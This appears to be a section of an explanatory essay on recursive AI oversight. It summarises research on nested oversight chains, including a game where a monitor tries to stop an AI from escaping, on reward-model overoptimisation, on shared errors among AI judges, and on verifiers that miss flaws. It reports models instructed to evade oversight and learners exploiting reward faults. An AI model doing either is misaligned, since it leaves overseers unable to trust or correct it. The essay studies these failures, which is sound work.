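The chain works only if the overseer wins at every step, so its chance of success is the product of the overseer's chances of winning each step. Adding steps makes each opponent easier to oversee but also adds more points where the chain can fail. Engels and colleagues calculated the product for every number of steps from one to 20 and picked the number with the highest chance of success.

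The next table applies their formula to three invented games in which both sides improve at the same rate. The gap is the difference in general rating between the first overseer and the final system. The head start is how much better an overseer plays than an opponent with the same general rating.

| Steps | Gap 1,000, head start 800 | Gap 400, head start 400 | Gap 400, no head start |
|---|---|---|---|
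| 1 | 24% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 72% | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% | 3% |
| 6 | 86% | 44% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 84% | 31% | 0.03% |

When overseeing is much easier than evading oversight, a chain of oversight steps can span a capability gap that is too large for a single step. If the overseer has no initial advantage, each added step makes oversight less reliable.

In the real games, a group of players looked for a hidden killer among them (the party game Mafia), a judge chose between two debaters, a reviewer looked for hidden malicious code, and a monitor tried to stop an AI from escaping a fictional company. For a gap of 400 points and the best number of steps, the estimated success rates were:

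| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Hidden code | 10.0% |
| Escape | 9.4% |

The figure for debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

The trends with model capability are more encouraging than the success rates. In the debate and escape games, more capable models were better overseers but no better at evading oversight. In Mafia, they improved at both, but more at overseeing. In the hidden-code game, they improved more at evading, because they were more likely to write malicious code that worked. They were no better at hiding it.

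Nobody has run the chains these figures describe. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, using AI models in every role. The models that misbehaved were instructed to do so and didn't have real misaligned goals. The models are also much less capable than current ones. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that an overseer that wins its game produces a trustworthy overseer for the next one. The second assumption is a large one, because winning a game of Mafia doesn't make the opponent trustworthy. Still, the multiplication applies to any chain that can't recover from a failed step. If each of ten independent steps succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed only about 90% of the time.

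### Retraining on fresh feedback

A scheme can do better if later rounds repair earlier mistakes. When a learner has exploited a fault in its reward model, its outputs show where the fault is. Developers can collect new comparisons of those outputs, train a better reward model and then train the learner again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of this process.

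The set-up was like Gao and colleagues'. A large reward model supplied the true score in place of people, and a small one trained the learner. In each round, the large model compared pairs of the latest learner's responses to 1,000 instructions.

Overoptimisation fell with each round. In the first round, the true score dropped below zero once the learner had moved far from its original behaviour. By the fourth round, the true score stayed positive at that distance if the learner had restarted from its original state in each round. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth whatever the researchers tried.

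Keeping the comparisons from all the rounds worked best, partly because there were more of them. But the later rounds also beat the first with the same amount of data.

Restarting the learner was the most reliable choice. When the researchers instead continued training the last round's learner, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, and its average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Partly returning it to its earlier state helped on average, but the runs that had overoptimised most still didn't recover. This gives some support to Demski's plan to pool all the feedback and restart from the beginning, since a better judge in round three may not be able to undo what the learner picked up in round one.

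However, the experiment assumes away the main difficulty of recursive oversight. It treated the large reward model's scores as the truth, so they were by definition as accurate in the fourth round as in the first. Human judgments may not stay equally accurate, especially if the learner's work becomes harder to judge as it improves. The learner also had only 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may not carry over to larger models.

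### Errors that judges share

Fresh feedback corrects only the mistakes the judge notices. If the judge is another AI model, it may make the same mistakes as the learner. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce given their accuracy. They then had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult questions, without giving the judges an answer key.

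Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama did better when the two models answered the questions as multiple choice, getting 51% correct against Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

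A model judging its own work is the extreme case. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

Across 12 pairs of models, Goel and colleagues found that strong students gained less from a weak teacher's labels on tasks where the two already made similar mistakes. Among 130 models, they also found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These are correlations among models that are now old. If the trend has continued, AI judges will become less independent of the models they assess just as people rely more on those judges.

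Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In their example, the judges' error rates are 10% and 5%. If the errors are independent, both judges accept only 0.5% of false claims. If the errors overlap as much as possible, both accept 5%, and the less accurate judge adds nothing. With a correlation of 0.3, which is about what Gorbett and colleagues found among AI models, both accept about 2.5%. Adding the less accurate judge then halves the number of missed errors, instead of cutting it by 90% as it would if the errors were independent.

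Choosing judges from different model families helped little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 models to tell true claims from false ones. Pairing classifiers from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both classifiers in a pair still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse. Differences in accuracy mattered more than model family.

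Large panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. The usual formula for how many independent votes n judges are worth, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), gives 2.2 for this panel. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that averaging can suppress the errors of individual judges but not the errors they all share. Adding a different kind of judge may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another type of AI judge.

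At higher levels, there is rarely an answer key to expose errors that judges share. As a partial substitute, Gorbett and colleagues propose asking both judges about two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. In the worst case they measured, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check alone could establish that at least 11% were.

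The head of personnel could likewise ask two assistants whether a hiring plan is legal and, separately, whether it breaks any law. But this check misses a wrong answer that both assistants give consistently. If neither knows about the pay law, both will say that the plan is legal and that it breaks no law.

### Building hard answers from easy ones

A model can also supply its own feedback by combining its answers to easier questions, much as the book-summarising models built on summaries of shorter sections. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when this works. The model answers the parts of a harder problem, a given rule combines the answers, and the model trains on the result. It then repeats this on even harder problems, without anyone checking the answers.

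The combined answer can be wrong because the model got at least one part wrong, which has probability ε, or because the rule for combining parts gives a wrong whole even when every part is right, which has probability ξ. The combined answers are therefore wrong at most ε + ξ of the time, and they make better training labels than the model's direct answers whenever ε + ξ is below the model's error rate on the whole problem. To guarantee that training on them reduces errors, Shin and colleagues need ε + ξ to be less than half the model's current error rate, even with unlimited data and perfect training.

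For example, suppose the model gets 40% of the harder problems wrong, gets at least one part wrong in 5% of them, and combines the parts with a rule that fails in 3% of them. Then at most 8% of the combined labels are wrong, and with enough data the retrained model's error rate is at most 16%.

Small differences in accuracy in the early rounds can become large. In one experiment, models learned to find routes through a single room, then trained on mazes with one more room each round, up to 13. By the end, a model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on the larger mazes, while one that started at 79.9% averaged 19.4%. If errors were independent, joining the original one-room routes without retraining would average roughly 96% and 25%. So the models learned to solve whole mazes directly, but the retraining added some errors.

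Starting with better answers doesn't help when the rule for combining them is wrong. In an addition task, the rule added two blocks of digits separately and wrote the results next to each other. For 1160 + 2245 this gives 33 and 105, or 33105, when the right answer is 3405. Models trained on labels made this way improved at first and then got worse. Leaving out the sums where the rule fails restored the improvement, and the models still learned to carry digits from one block to the next. But the researchers knew exactly when the rule would fail. If the rules in a hiring plan are each harmless but together exclude older applicants, someone has to notice the problem before anyone can write a filter for it.

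Training on correct labels can also leave gaps in what a model can do. Shin and colleagues trained a model to combine short text-processing commands. On new combinations, it averaged 88% when the commands had appeared in other combinations during training, but 46% when it had learned them only individually. More rounds of the same training would not necessarily fill such gaps.

### When the verifier's own statistics look good

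Developers who measure errors with the same verifier that trains the learner may not see when errors begin to grow, and so may not know when to stop. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, tested this with a weaker model that answered school mathematics questions. A verifier without the answer key accepted or rejected each answer, a stronger model replaced the rejected ones, and the weaker model trained on the replacements.

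The verifier's estimate of the error rate in the final answers stayed at about 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. Retraining had made the cheap model worse, but the verifier's estimates did not reflect this. The researchers ran the experiment only once, so the exact way the error rate changed may be unusual, but the gap between the estimated and true rates was already large before any retraining.

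The verifier also missed more errors from better models. It accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong answers and 55% of those from a model 28 times larger, presumably because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. On harder problems, a stronger verifier missed only about 5% of wrong answers, but it rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. So it caught more errors partly by rejecting answers more readily, including correct ones, which would quickly waste a lot of good work.

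Rajput and colleagues argue that even if this scheme worked, it would stop improving before removing all errors, because the learner never trains on corrections for mistakes the verifier accepts. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and the verifier misses 40% of those errors, about 8% of all answers stay wrong, except any the learner fixes by becoming more capable in general. In a simulation where retraining did help, the true error rate fell from 33% to 25% and then levelled off, while the verifier's estimate was 4.6%.

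In the simulation, using four verifiers brought the error rate down to 14%. Checking a random 40% of answers against the truth brought it down only to 22%, because most of those checks covered cases the verifier already handled well. However, the simulation assumed that the four verifiers had independent blind spots, which is mostly not true of real AI judges.

### What makes errors shrink

Suppose 10% of the hiring assistant's plans are flawed, 7% in ways the head of personnel would recognise and 3% in ways she would miss. Each round of retraining halves the recognisable flaws but adds flaws she would recognise to another 1% of plans and flaws she would miss to another 0.5%.

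| Round | Flaws she recognises | Flaws she misses | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 4.5% | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| 6 | 2.1% | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 8.0% | 10.0% |

Errors shrink for three rounds and then grow. By the tenth round the plans are as bad as when she started, but she sees flaws in only 2% of them and would reasonably think retraining had worked. The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows whenever some flaws go unnoticed and training keeps adding to them.

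Errors keep shrinking only if each round removes more flaws than it adds, including flaws the previous judge missed. This requires information from outside the loop, such as a test, the actual result of a plan, or a judge who makes different mistakes. More rounds with the same judge don't provide that information, and adding judges who make the same mistakes provides very little. The learner also has to be able to unlearn earlier mistakes. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, this worked best when the learner restarted from its original state.

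A company can often find such information for single plans. If an employment lawyer who recognised all the missed flaws read 300 random plans after the third round, she would find 13 or 14 of those flaws on average, and the company could train on her verdicts. It is much less clear who could take the lawyer's place at the higher meta-levels, because nobody has comparable expertise in judging which methods of learning values go wrong.
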